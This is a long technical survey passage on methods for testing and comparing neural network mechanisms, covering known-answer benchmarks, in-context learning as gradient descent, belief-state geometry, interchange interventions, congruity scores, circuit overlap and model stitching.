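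The obvious objection to known-answer tests is that a method might work on a system someone built but fail on a trained one, or the reverse. Lindner and colleagues largely concede this and call success on compiled models "a minimum bar". Gupta and colleagues go further and argue that a method that fails on their small, simple models won't find accurate circuits in the largest language models either.

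A failure on a built system is evidence about trained networks only if they share its cause. Ablation misled Jonas and Kording because different games shared the same circuits, and trained networks also reuse their parts. Plain edge attribution patching, however, may have failed because of unusually small gradients, which could be a side effect of InterpBench's training. Researchers therefore need to find out why a method failed before they reject it.

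Gupta and colleagues checked how closely their InterpBench models resembled ordinarily trained networks. In one task that they plotted, the InterpBench model's weights were distributed much more like an ordinarily trained network's than the Tracr model's were. In 11 tasks, they also removed every part that ACDC rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. The InterpBench results tracked those for ordinarily trained networks better than the Tracr results did.

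These checks are encouraging, but they don't show that the circuits resemble those in ordinarily trained networks. Ordinary training doesn't force a network to confine a computation to a few heads and make the others irrelevant. The computation may be spread over many parts that each contribute a little, in which case there may be no sharp boundary for a method to find. Each InterpBench model also performs only one task, while a language model performs many with the same weights.

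The more natural a test system is, the less researchers usually know about it. Han's networks went through ordinary training, but the researchers knew only their architecture, training data and task, not the algorithm that each had learned. Researchers know the whole algorithm of a Tracr model, but the model is compiled rather than trained. They can partly address this problem by testing the methods on several networks that perform the same task, from compiled to ordinarily trained, and checking whether the methods rank in the same order on all the networks whose algorithms are known. For the ordinarily trained network, whose algorithm is unknown, they can instead use Lindsay's approach and test each method's predictions about new interventions.

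## Comparing trained transformers with optimal or hand-built algorithms

A trained network can match a known algorithm, such as one for modular addition, in its outputs, in the information a decoder can read from its activity, or in the causal steps from input to output. A match in outputs does not guarantee a match in decodable information, which in turn does not guarantee a match in causal steps.

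Most of this work concerns transformers, which process their input as a series of tokens, such as words or parts of words. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but the model can still learn a new task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a prompt pairs "cat" with "chat" and "dog" with "chien", a model may well continue "house" with "maison".

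### Gradient descent in an attention layer

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that a transformer learns from the examples in a prompt by running gradient descent on them as it processes them. Gradient descent is the usual way of training a network, changing its weights in small steps that reduce its error. In their proposal, the weights that change belong to a small model that exists only in the transformer's activity, while the transformer's own weights stay fixed.

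The test task was linear regression. The prompt contains pairs (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) and a query for which the network must predict *y*. With a single input number, the small model is *y* = *wx*, and one step of gradient descent over *N* pairs changes *w* by

Δ*w* = −(*η*/*N*) Σ (*wxᵢ* − *yᵢ*) *xᵢ*

where *η* is the step size. Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1. The step raises *w* to 0.05 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 0.5, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 1.5.

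An attention head can compute the same sum. It scores how well each example fits the query, computes a value from each example, and adds up the values weighted by their scores. Von Oswald and colleagues chose weights by hand so that the score is the example's input times the query's input, and the value is the starting model's error on that example.

| Example | Score | Value | Score × value |
|---|---|---|---|
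| (1, 2) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0 − 4 = −4 | −24 |

The total is −30. A final weight matrix multiplies it by *η*/*N*, or 0.05, to get −1.5, and the readout flips the sign to give 1.5. Ordinary attention would first pass the scores through softmax, a function that makes them positive and add up to 1. The construction leaves out softmax, so it applies to "linear" attention.

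Least squares, which finds the weight with the smallest total error, gives *w* = 2 and predicts 6. This prompt therefore separates the two hypotheses only if the step size is fixed beforehand, because a single step of size 0.4 also reaches *w* = 2. On a second prompt, with the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), one step of size 0.4 predicts 12 for an input of 3, while least squares still predicts 6. Comparing outputs therefore requires many prompts and the same step size for all of them.

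Von Oswald and colleagues compared a trained single layer of linear attention with a hand-built one. They trained the first on random regression problems, with ten examples of ten input numbers each, and tuned the step size of the second to perform as well as possible. On 10,000 new problems, the two layers made nearly identical predictions, and their predictions changed in nearly the same way when the query changed.

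Two different algorithms could still agree this closely, as the researchers acknowledge, so they went further:

- They corrected the trained weights for an arbitrary difference in scale and averaged them with the hand-built ones. The averaged layer had the same error as either.
- They made the inputs larger than any in training, and both layers got worse in the same way.
- They applied each layer 50 times in a row with a reduced step, and the error fell equally for both.

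The weights are the best evidence here. A layer this simple has no other parts that could run a second algorithm, so if its weights match an algorithm's, it performs the same steps. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) examined whether training would find such weights. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), the layer with the best possible weights performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the step differently in different directions. But the layer can implement few algorithms, and least squares is not one of them, so the match reflects the architecture as much as the task.

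### Deeper and more ordinary transformers

With more layers, the trained networks outperformed plain gradient descent run for as many steps as there were layers. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they call GD++ described the networks better. GD++ multiplies the inputs by *I* − *γXXᵀ* before each step, where *X* holds the example inputs and *γ* is a tuned constant. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they are largest. For example, if the squared inputs add up to 4 in one direction and 1 in another, *γ* = 0.1 changes these totals to 1.44 and 0.81, so one step size suits both directions fairly well.

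GD++ matched both the weights and the outputs of a two-layer network that used the same weights in both layers. For a network with five layers, each with its own weights, the researchers had to tune a step size and a *γ* for every layer, ten numbers in all. The predictions of GD++ and the network then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the trained and hand-built weights generally no longer worked. The evidence for the deeper network is therefore mostly about outputs, and the researchers had changed the reference algorithm after the original one failed to fit.

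*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that the deeper networks implement a second-order method rather than gradient descent. Second-order methods use the curvature of the error as well as its slope. GD++ also corrects for curvature, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear. Both methods end up near the least-squares answer, so telling them apart would require looking at how the error falls from layer to layer.

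Softmax also weakened the match. A single softmax layer could not reproduce one step of gradient descent, although two heads could roughly cancel the distortion by subtracting one output from the other. When the inputs and outputs of the examples came as separate tokens, a two-layer network seemed to use its first layer to copy each output next to its input. Its error then fell to that of one gradient step rather than two.

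### The dispute over pretrained language models

Von Oswald and colleagues suspected that in-context learning in language models arises through similar mechanisms, though they expected their findings to explain only part of it. They call their trained networks mesa-optimisers, meaning learned networks that run their own optimisation process. Whether language models are also mesa-optimisers depends on whether the result extends to models not trained on regression problems.

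In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that the evidence does not support extending the gradient-descent account to pretrained language models. Showing that some weights can perform gradient descent does not show that training on ordinary text produces such weights. The earlier networks were trained only on prompts made up of regression examples, whereas a language model's training text is not laid out as a series of solved examples.

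They also compared the hand-built weights with those of LLaMa-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. In a model of that size, over 99.99% of the entries in two of the hand-built matrices would be zero, while LLaMa-7B's matrices are far less sparse. This objection is weaker than it looks, because only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction. A network could therefore do exactly the same computation with hardly any zeros in the separate matrices.

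Shen and colleagues' argument from order is better. Gradient descent on a batch of examples averages over them, so their order makes no difference, but language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B eight examples in ten different orders, its outputs varied more than those of copies trained on the same examples, even with training rules that can depend on order. This rules out exact equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent, but the model could still use a process that resembles gradient descent and weights some positions in the prompt more heavily than others.

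The main experiment compared two ways of giving LLaMa-7B the same one to eight examples. The researchers either put the examples in the prompt with the query, or trained the model on them by gradient descent and then prompted it with the query alone. They measured accuracy and the overlap in the ten most probable next tokens. This overlap was consistently smaller between the two methods than between two prompts with the examples in different orders.

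However, most pairs of models trained by gradient descent with different settings also had little overlap with each other, so low overlap with in-context learning is weak evidence about the mechanism. The experiment also changed either all the weights or one matrix in one layer, because searching for every possible internal model would have taken too much computation. The result is evidence against the claim that in-context learning equals ordinary fine-tuning, but it hardly tests whether a layer runs gradient descent on a small model held in its activity.

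A difference in efficiency is more informative. On a dataset of news articles, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512. Shen and colleagues report that in-context learning did about as well with far fewer examples, probably because the model recognises the task and draws on what it already knows. *Learning without training* (2025) cites the supporting finding that giving the examples random labels does not dramatically reduce performance. An algorithm that learned the task from those labels should do badly.

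Shen and colleagues called the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent "an open hypothesis", and later papers have not settled the question. *Learning without training* notes that work on standard transformers has largely used prompts made of input-output pairs. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers "may" learn to classify in context by a form of gradient descent. *Context Collapse* presents gradient descent as one of several theoretical perspectives, alongside the view that transformers average over the hypotheses that fit the prompt. The evidence for gradient descent is good for small networks trained on regression, but for language models it mostly shows that they could work this way.

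### Mapping the states of one agent onto another

Averaging over hypotheses is also what an ideal learner does. An agent is Bayes-optimal if it gets the best possible average result, given how likely each version of a task is. Suppose that a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. After *h* heads and *t* tails, the optimal prediction for heads is

(*h* + 1) / (*h* + *t* + 2)

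or 0.6 after two heads and a tail. The agent needs to remember only the two counts.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, studied recurrent networks rather than transformers. They meta-trained each network by having it practise on thousands of short versions of a task, such as coins with different biases, until it learned to adapt to a new one. They used ten prediction tasks and four "bandit" tasks, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents.

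To compare what went on inside, the researchers treated both agents as state machines. At each step, a state machine combines its current state with the new input to produce an output and the next state. One machine simulates another if there is a mapping *φ* from the second machine's states to its own that meets two conditions:

- If both machines get the same inputs from the start, mapping the second machine's state at any step gives the first machine's state at that step.
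- A state and its mapped counterpart give the same output for every input.

Mikulik and colleagues trained a small network to serve as the state map *φ* and tested it on 500 new episodes. They measured how far the mapped states were from the real ones, and how much the output changed when one machine continued from a mapped state.

The Bayes-optimal agents simulated the trained networks very well. In the other direction, the states mapped reasonably well, but the outputs sometimes differed noticeably. The researchers think this is because the networks remember more than they need. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave a network in different states. Both states can be mapped to that pair of counts, but the counts alone don't determine which state the network is in.

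The successful direction adds limited evidence beyond equal behaviour. Whenever two machines always behave alike and one keeps only distinctions that affect future outputs, that machine can simulate the other. For example, an agent that stores the whole list of flips and recounts them for each prediction works differently from an agent that keeps running totals, but it still passes, because counting the flips in its list maps each of its states to the right totals. The test does show that a small network can read the counts from the trained network's state, which equal behaviour alone would not guarantee.

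Even a match between states needs a control, because in the bandit tasks the states of untrained networks often mapped about as well as those of trained ones. A random recurrent network tends to reach a different state after every history, so a flexible mapping can recover almost anything about the past. The researchers therefore require both the states and the outputs to match.

The less successful direction comes closer to testing causal steps. Much like an interchange intervention, it puts a state computed from the counts into the network and checks what the network does next. A poor result is still hard to interpret, because the researchers filled in only the few main dimensions of the network's activity and set the others to their averages. After training, those main dimensions held 88% to 97% of the variance, but the others could still have affected the output.

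Bayes-optimal agents are not sensitive to risk or to situations they know little about. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the meta-training to make agents sensitive to both, and reports that this worked. This is some evidence that Bayes-optimal behaviour depends on the training goal and wouldn't appear in every meta-trained agent with a memory.

### The beliefs of an optimal predictor

The same idea applies to predicting text, where the thing to keep track of may change with every token. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. One simple example emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Its hidden states are "about to emit 0", "about to emit 1" and "about to emit a random digit". An observer who sees only the digits can at best assign a probability to each state. This list of probabilities is the belief state, and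 Bayes' rule updates it after each token *x*:

new *b*(*j*) = Σ *b*(*i*) *T*(*i*, *j*, *x*) / Pr(*x*)

Here *b*(*i*) is the observer's old belief that the process is in state *i*, *T*(*i*, *j*, *x*) is the probability that the process in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*, and Pr(*x*) is the probability the observer gave to *x*.

| Digits seen | About to emit 0 | About to emit 1 | About to emit a random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
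|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The three rows are different beliefs that give the same prediction for the next digit but lead to different predictions for later digits. A network that stored only its next-digit prediction would lose information it needs to predict those later digits.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small four-layer transformers to predict the tokens of such processes. Then they fitted a linear probe, a regression that estimates the belief *b* from the network's activity *a*:

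*b* ≈ *Wa* + *c*

The main process, Mess3, has three hidden states. The possible beliefs about which state it is in, drawn as points in a triangle, form a fractal, and the probe recovered this pattern from the 64 numbers in the last layer. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe placed every point at the centre of the triangle, so it could not have produced the fractal by itself.

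A second process gives better evidence than the Mess3 fractal. In Mess3, the next-token predictions have essentially the same geometry as the beliefs, so the probe may have found only the network's predictions. The second process emits two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. Many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variance in the distances between their representations in the network, while distances between next-token predictions explained 31%.

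For this process, no single layer held the whole pattern, and Shai and colleagues found it only by joining the activity of all the layers. Joining the layers gives the probe several times as many inputs, which makes a good fit easier. The result also leaves open whether any later step in the network combines the information spread across the layers.

A perfect predictor must have the information in its beliefs somewhere, so decoding it partly just confirms that the network predicts well. The real discovery is that the network represents the beliefs linearly, which the task alone doesn't require. A hand-built transformer solves the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues say that they had not tested whether the network performs Bayesian updates. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe how researchers found many kinds of decodable information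 between 2016 and 2019, and they urge similar care about what its presence implies.

### How attention builds the beliefs

Bayes' rule works through the tokens one at a time, each belief depending on the one before. An attention layer handles all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a layer could do instead. It can start from the belief before any tokens, *π*, and add a separate correction for each token:

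belief = *π* + Σ (Pr(state now | token *s*) − *π*)

For the digits 1, 0 in the small example, this gives 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, whereas the correct belief is 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The −1/3 is not a valid probability. It arises because the sum leaves out what the two digits imply together, and a later stage has to correct it.

In one-layer transformers trained on Mess3, the activity after attention formed a fractal that differed from the belief geometry and matched what the theory of separate corrections predicts. The MLP block then turned this fractal into one that closely matched the true beliefs. The theory also predicted the attention weights, which fall by a constant factor with each step back. For one version of the process the factor was 0.55, so a token three places back gets about a sixth of the current token's weight.

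This is evidence about causal steps because it covers the weights and intermediate results as well as the final activity. It also shows that the steps differ from the textbook algorithm. Someone who probed only the last layer would have found the right beliefs and might have concluded that the network applied Bayes' rule token by token.

### Belief states in pretrained language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The researchers designed 30 of the hidden Markov models themselves, so those 30 are unlikely to appear in the language models' training data. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled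 off.

The three kinds of agreement did not occur together. The largest Qwen model typically predicted about as well as a rule that knows the process but uses only the last three to five letters. Yet linear probes recovered the full belief states well in every model, explaining 83% to 99% of their variance at the best layer. For most combinations of model and process, a readout trained on a middle layer even predicted the next letter better than the model's own output did, so the models evidently contain information that their outputs don't fully reflect.

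The probes passed several checks. Shuffled and random beliefs gave very low scores. Results were similar when each prompt was split into separate stretches for fitting and testing, except for some versions of one family of processes, so leaks between neighbouring positions are not the main explanation. A probe fitted for one version of a process also worked better on similar versions than on dissimilar ones. But it carried over better than the beliefs themselves would allow, so part of what the probes read must be common to a whole family. The researchers chose processes that the models could predict nearly optimally, so the results don't show how often language models track beliefs in general.

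Balcells and colleagues also intervened on the directions of activity that the probes had found. Patching and steering left the predictions about as good as before, but substituting an unrelated point from the same directions made them much worse. Later layers therefore use this information, which probing alone could not have shown.

The interventions do not show how a language model computes each new belief. Researchers could test this by changing the belief at one letter and measuring the beliefs at later letters. If the model computes each belief from the previous one, the later beliefs should change as Bayes' rule predicts. If it adds up separate corrections from the letters themselves, as the one-layer transformers do, the later beliefs should hardly change.

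## Deciding whether two artificial networks share a mechanism

Researchers can set any unit in an artificial network to any value, which they cannot do in a brain. They can therefore test a claim about a network's mechanism by changing one of the supposed steps and seeing what happens to the later ones.

### Swapping activity between inputs

The main tool is the interchange intervention, which Gupta and colleagues used to train their InterpBench networks. The researcher runs the network on a base input, replaces the activity of one part with the activity that part has on a source input, and checks whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts.

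Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. It could compute *a* + *b* and then add *c*, or compute *b* + *c* and then add *a*. Both algorithms always give the same answer, so ordinary testing cannot distinguish them. The table shows what a swap does when the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 7).

| What the swapped part holds | Its value on the source | Output after the swap |
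|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| The final answer | 16 | 16 |
| Nothing that affects the output | Any | 6 |

The researcher repeats this swap for many pairs of inputs. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. An algorithm that predicts the output correctly for every swap is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly captures the effects of interventions.

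Often no single unit holds the variable. Suppose the network has two hidden units with activity (*a* + *b*) + 3*c* and (*a* + *b*) − *c*, and outputs their average. Swapping the first unit gives an output of 15 and swapping the second gives 7, and neither algorithm predicts these results. Researchers therefore use an alignment map to convert the activity into new coordinates, then swap one coordinate and convert back. Here the coordinates are *a* + *b* and *c*, which both equal 3 on the base input. Replacing *a* + *b* with 9 and converting back sets the hidden units to 18 and 6, which gives an output of 12, as the first algorithm predicts.

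### When the alignment map does the work

The map in this example is linear, and most studies allow only linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, it can align any network perfectly with any algorithm, under two fairly weak assumptions. These are that different inputs always produce different hidden activity, and that for every possible output there is some hidden activity that would produce it.

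The two-unit adding network violates the first assumption. It has the same hidden activity for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), although *b* + *c* is 5 for the first and 4 for the second, so no map from that activity can recover *b* + *c*. But a large network with continuous activity will rarely respond identically to two inputs, even if its weights are random.

A complicated map can succeed by working like a lookup table. It decodes the input from the hidden activity, calculates the algorithm's variable itself, and after the swap produces whatever activity makes the later layers give the required answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network provides little more than a record of its input.

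Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks with random weights. In a task that compares pairs of symbols, nonlinear maps reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy. They then used Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes, and the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names (indirect object identification). Their maps reached 100% accuracy with randomly initialised models, and could also align the algorithm with the smallest trained models, which cannot do the task.

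Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they sometimes don't. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. They did find, however, that the map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training progressed. Researchers could therefore report the simplest kind of map that works for a trained network and the simplest that works for an untrained control. If a linear map works only after training, it probably reflects something the network learned.

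### Several explanations of one small network

Even with simple maps, more than one algorithm may pass the test. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. The problem arises whether researchers start from a proposed algorithm and look for it in the network, or extract a circuit first and then interpret it.

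This can happen in a third adding network, which has three hidden units that copy *a*, *b* and *c*, and an output unit that adds them. With the same base and source as before, swapping the first two units together gives 12, as the first algorithm predicts. Swapping the last two together gives 13, as the second predicts. Both algorithms pass for every pair of inputs, but the network computes neither partial sum, because it adds all three numbers in one step.

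An interchange intervention shows that some units carry the information in a variable and that later steps use it as the algorithm would. It does not show that the network calculates the variable as a separate step. Two networks that pass a test for the same algorithm may therefore still work differently.

### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid this problem by comparing whole families of networks. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test, called congruity, estimates this without requiring anyone to say what the algorithms are:

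1. Take two versions of each network, made by altering parts that have no effect on the task. The altered network should still use the same algorithm.
2. Check whether the first network's activity is at least as close to that of its own second version as to that of the other network. Score 1 if it is and 0 if not.
3. Do the same starting from the other network.
4. Repeat this *n* times, add up the scores to get *s*, and calculate

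congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

Closeness means how well a linear mapping turns each network's activity into the other's. If the networks share an algorithm, a network's own second version should be closer in about half the comparisons, by chance, so *s* is about *n* and congruity is close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own second version, *s* is 2*n* and congruity is 0. For example, ten rounds give 20 comparisons, and if a network's own second version is closer in 14 of them, congruity is 0.6.

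Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four begin by sorting the list, and one of these then checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates. One of them replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any two counts are equal. For example, the shorter list 3, 1, 2 becomes 2, 0, 1, which has no repeats, while 1, 2, 2 becomes 0, 1, 1, which has a repeated 1.

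The researchers compiled each algorithm into a transformer and used the InterpBench training method to produce 100 further networks that implement it. These networks had two to six layers and varied greatly in width. All 600 were over 96% accurate, so accuracy was almost useless for telling which algorithm a network used.

Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between that group and the other two algorithms. The 0.43 seems to include comparisons of each sorting algorithm with itself. If those scored close to 1, pairs of different sorting algorithms would average only about 0.24. The test still separated the two groups almost completely, even though the networks within each group had very different architectures.

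### Congruity in language models

Sun and Toneva ran a less artificial test on GPT-2 and Pythia models. Earlier studies of indirect object identification had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit, and that Pythia models of all sizes use a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten versions of each model by giving attention heads outside its circuit the activity they would have had if the two names in the sentence had been swapped. They then compared the models' activity on 200 sentences.

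Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier circuit studies, and Pythia models matched each other even when their sizes were very different. However, congruity was raised between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, and between Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small. The researchers suggest that these models might have similar heads for copying the name to the output, but they did not test this.

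The language models are also a weaker test than the 600 built networks. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training data and design as well as circuits, and linear comparisons can pick up such differences, as Han and colleagues found with image-recognition networks. To separate these causes, researchers would need two models from one family that use different algorithms, or two from different families that use the same algorithm.

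Sun and Toneva also compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next word or punctuation mark and naming a word's part of speech. They expected the two to be most alike for tokens that depend mainly on grammar. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and, as predicted, higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. But 0.48 is above the average for the four sorting algorithms, even though those were at least closely related. A congruity score therefore means little without a comparison on the same task.

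### What the congruity test assumes

Sun and Toneva also prove when similar activity implies similar algorithms. Let *D* be the distance between two algorithms, defined as the furthest that any implementation of one lies from the nearest implementation of the other. Their upper limit has the form

*D* ≤ *κ*₁ + *κ*₂ + *d* + *e*

where *d* is the distance between the two networks' representations and *e* collects several error terms. Each *κ* is the largest distance between two implementations of the same algorithm. A very general description, such as "finds the right name", has many implementations that differ greatly, so its *κ* is large. With invented values of 2 for each *κ* and 0.1 for *d* and *e*, the formula says only that *D* is at most 4.2. Even a near-perfect match in activity then guarantees little about the algorithms.

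If the representations differ by more than the errors allow, the algorithms must also differ by some minimum amount. This minimum is small if slight changes to a circuit can cause large changes in its representations.

The proofs assume that the networks give similar outputs, that a small change in a circuit causes at most a proportionate change in its representations, and that the parts of the circuit that matter can be recovered from those representations. The first assumption is easy to check, but the last is close to what the researcher wants to find out. The test also requires finding parts that don't matter for the task. This is easier than finding the whole circuit, but how general the comparison is depends on which parts the researcher changes. A high score also doesn't identify the shared algorithm.

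### Overlap between extracted circuits

Many researchers compare networks more directly by extracting a circuit from each and counting the parts they share. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) examined how much the result depends on the method. They trained eight-layer transformers to write the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. In one problem, the model has proofs of *p* and *q* and must prove "(*p* and *q*) or *r*". Some transformers were dense, meaning they could use all their weights, and others were weight-sparse, meaning training held a large share of their weights at zero.

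The researchers extracted three kinds of circuit:

- The core circuit is a compact set of parts that still gives the right answer when everything else is ablated.
- The extended support graph also includes parts that read, write or route the information.
- The fixed-loss pruning graph is the smallest tested set of parts that keeps the error below a chosen limit.

Overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of items in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of ten that share eight items have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. The table compares a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The first three rows use problems that both models solved, and the last two come from a separate analysis of individual weights.

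| What the lists contain | Overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, with ties settled by the order of the heads | 0.666 | 0.199 |
| Attention heads, with ties settled at random | 0.028 | – |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| Attention heads, ranked by the importance of their weights | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Individual weights | 0 | 0 |

Ties may explain why the two models appear to share most of their important heads in the first row. Many heads had equal scores, and the program always chose the earliest ones. Suppose each model has two top-scoring heads, which differ between the models, and the same 100 heads tie for the other eight places. If both lists take the first eight of those 100, the overlap is 0.67 even though the models have no important head in common. Choosing the eight at random gives an overlap of about 0.03. Between the first two rows,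 Sheng and Fu changed only the rule for ties.

The chance level also depends on how the researcher defines random selection. For groups of connections, Sheng and Fu made higher-scoring groups more likely to be selected, and the real overlap was then no better than chance. When every group was equally likely to be selected, the expected overlap fell to 0.126 and the same result looked statistically significant. Extracting a circuit twice from a single model gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but for the sparse model chance alone gave 0.75 to 0.77.

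The sizes of the circuits show how much the kind of circuit matters, which the overlap figures can't show because they pool all three kinds. The researchers compared models that had started reinforcement learning (training with rewards for right answers) from different earlier stages of training. Those that had first learned simple proofs and then harder ones had the smallest core circuits but, under the strictest error limit, the largest pruning graphs. Whether their mechanism is unusually compact therefore depends on which kind of circuit a study reports.

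None of this proves that the dense and sparse models work differently. In one example that Sheng and Fu drew in detail, both models read the relevant symbols, selected among them, wrote the result back and raised the score of the right command, but they used different parts to do it. The models may share a mechanism at the level of these steps but not at the level of heads or connections. A claim about shared circuits has to specify the level, the extraction method, the rule for ties and the chance baseline.

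An ablation in the same study gives firmer evidence about function. The researchers removed the parts of a sparse model that were in its circuits for combined proofs but not in its circuits for the simple steps. Accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the problem, while accuracy on the simple steps stayed above 99%. These parts evidently help combine steps, at least in the familiar format. The mechanism may be specific to that format, since similar models solved 96% of familiar problems but under 1% when the distracting premises followed a new pattern.

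### Joining two networks

Unlike CKA and regression, model stitching tests whether one network's later layers can use another's activity. It joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of a second. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), researchers normally freeze both networks and train only a small joining layer. If the combined network does about as well as the second network alone, they count the two as compatible at that point.

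*Model Stitching* (2023) reports that layers far apart in their networks could often be stitched with high accuracy, even though each layer supposedly discards some detail that the previous one kept. One explanation it suggests is that networks keep more detail than people assume. The paper still considers stitching more meaningful than measures based on geometry.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, looked for networks that should not be compatible. They used images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit. A sender that had learned to classify by colour alone worked when stitched to a receiver that had learned to classify by shape. The sender might still have passed on some information about shape, so the researchers removed the digits from its images, leaving only patches of colour. The receiver had been trained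 only on grey digits, which it classified with 99.0% accuracy. The stitched network classified the colour patches with 100% accuracy, wherever the researchers joined the two networks.

They then removed the sender as well, replacing it with ten random lists of numbers, one for each digit, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each list. These copies also stitched perfectly into a digit classifier.

The joining layer only has to turn ten clusters into ten patterns that the receiver recognises. For example, it can map the "red" cluster to the pattern for 0 and the "green" cluster to the pattern for 1. A successful stitch therefore shows that the sender separates the classes, but not that it does so in the same way as the receiver. A failed stitch is also inconclusive, because training may not have found a good joining layer.

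The most extreme cases are a somewhat unfair test of the method, because the researchers trained and tested the joining layer on a different task from the receiver's. But the original test with colour and shape, which used ordinary stitching on a task that both networks could do, was also misleading. The problem also extends beyond digits. Smith and colleagues report that they could stitch a network trained on photographs to one trained to recognise birdsong.

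*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes these failures to the method not accounting for the networks' invariances. The colour network ignores shape and the digit network ignores colour, but a test cannot reveal this if each digit always has the same distinctive background colour. A simple improvement would be to train the joining layer on these matched images and then test it on a 3 with the background colour of a 7. If the sender ignores shape, the stitched network should classify the image as a 7, while the receiver alone classifies it as a 3.

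How researchers train the joining layer also matters. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that training it to get the right answers can produce activity unlike anything the receiver normally has, and can make a layer score as more similar to a different layer than to itself. Researchers can instead train the joining layer to reproduce the receiver's own activity. This is stricter, but it is close to ordinary regression and may penalise differences that have no effect on later layers.

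*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights as a control, which can show how much the joining layer learns by itself. This control would probably have raised suspicion about the colour patches, since even random weights give different activity for red and green.

### Weight-sparse models as stand-ins

If two networks share a mechanism, researchers can study whichever is easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with most of their weights held at zero. Each part then has few connections, so computations are easier to trace. Across simple tasks, circuits from the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with a comparable error in predicting text. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of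 the sparse model intact severely impaired performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the sparse models' nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. This makes the sparse models useful for developing methods, but it also means that an explanation cannot carry over to a dense model weight by weight. In Sheng and Fu's comparison, even the most important heads differed between the dense and sparse models.

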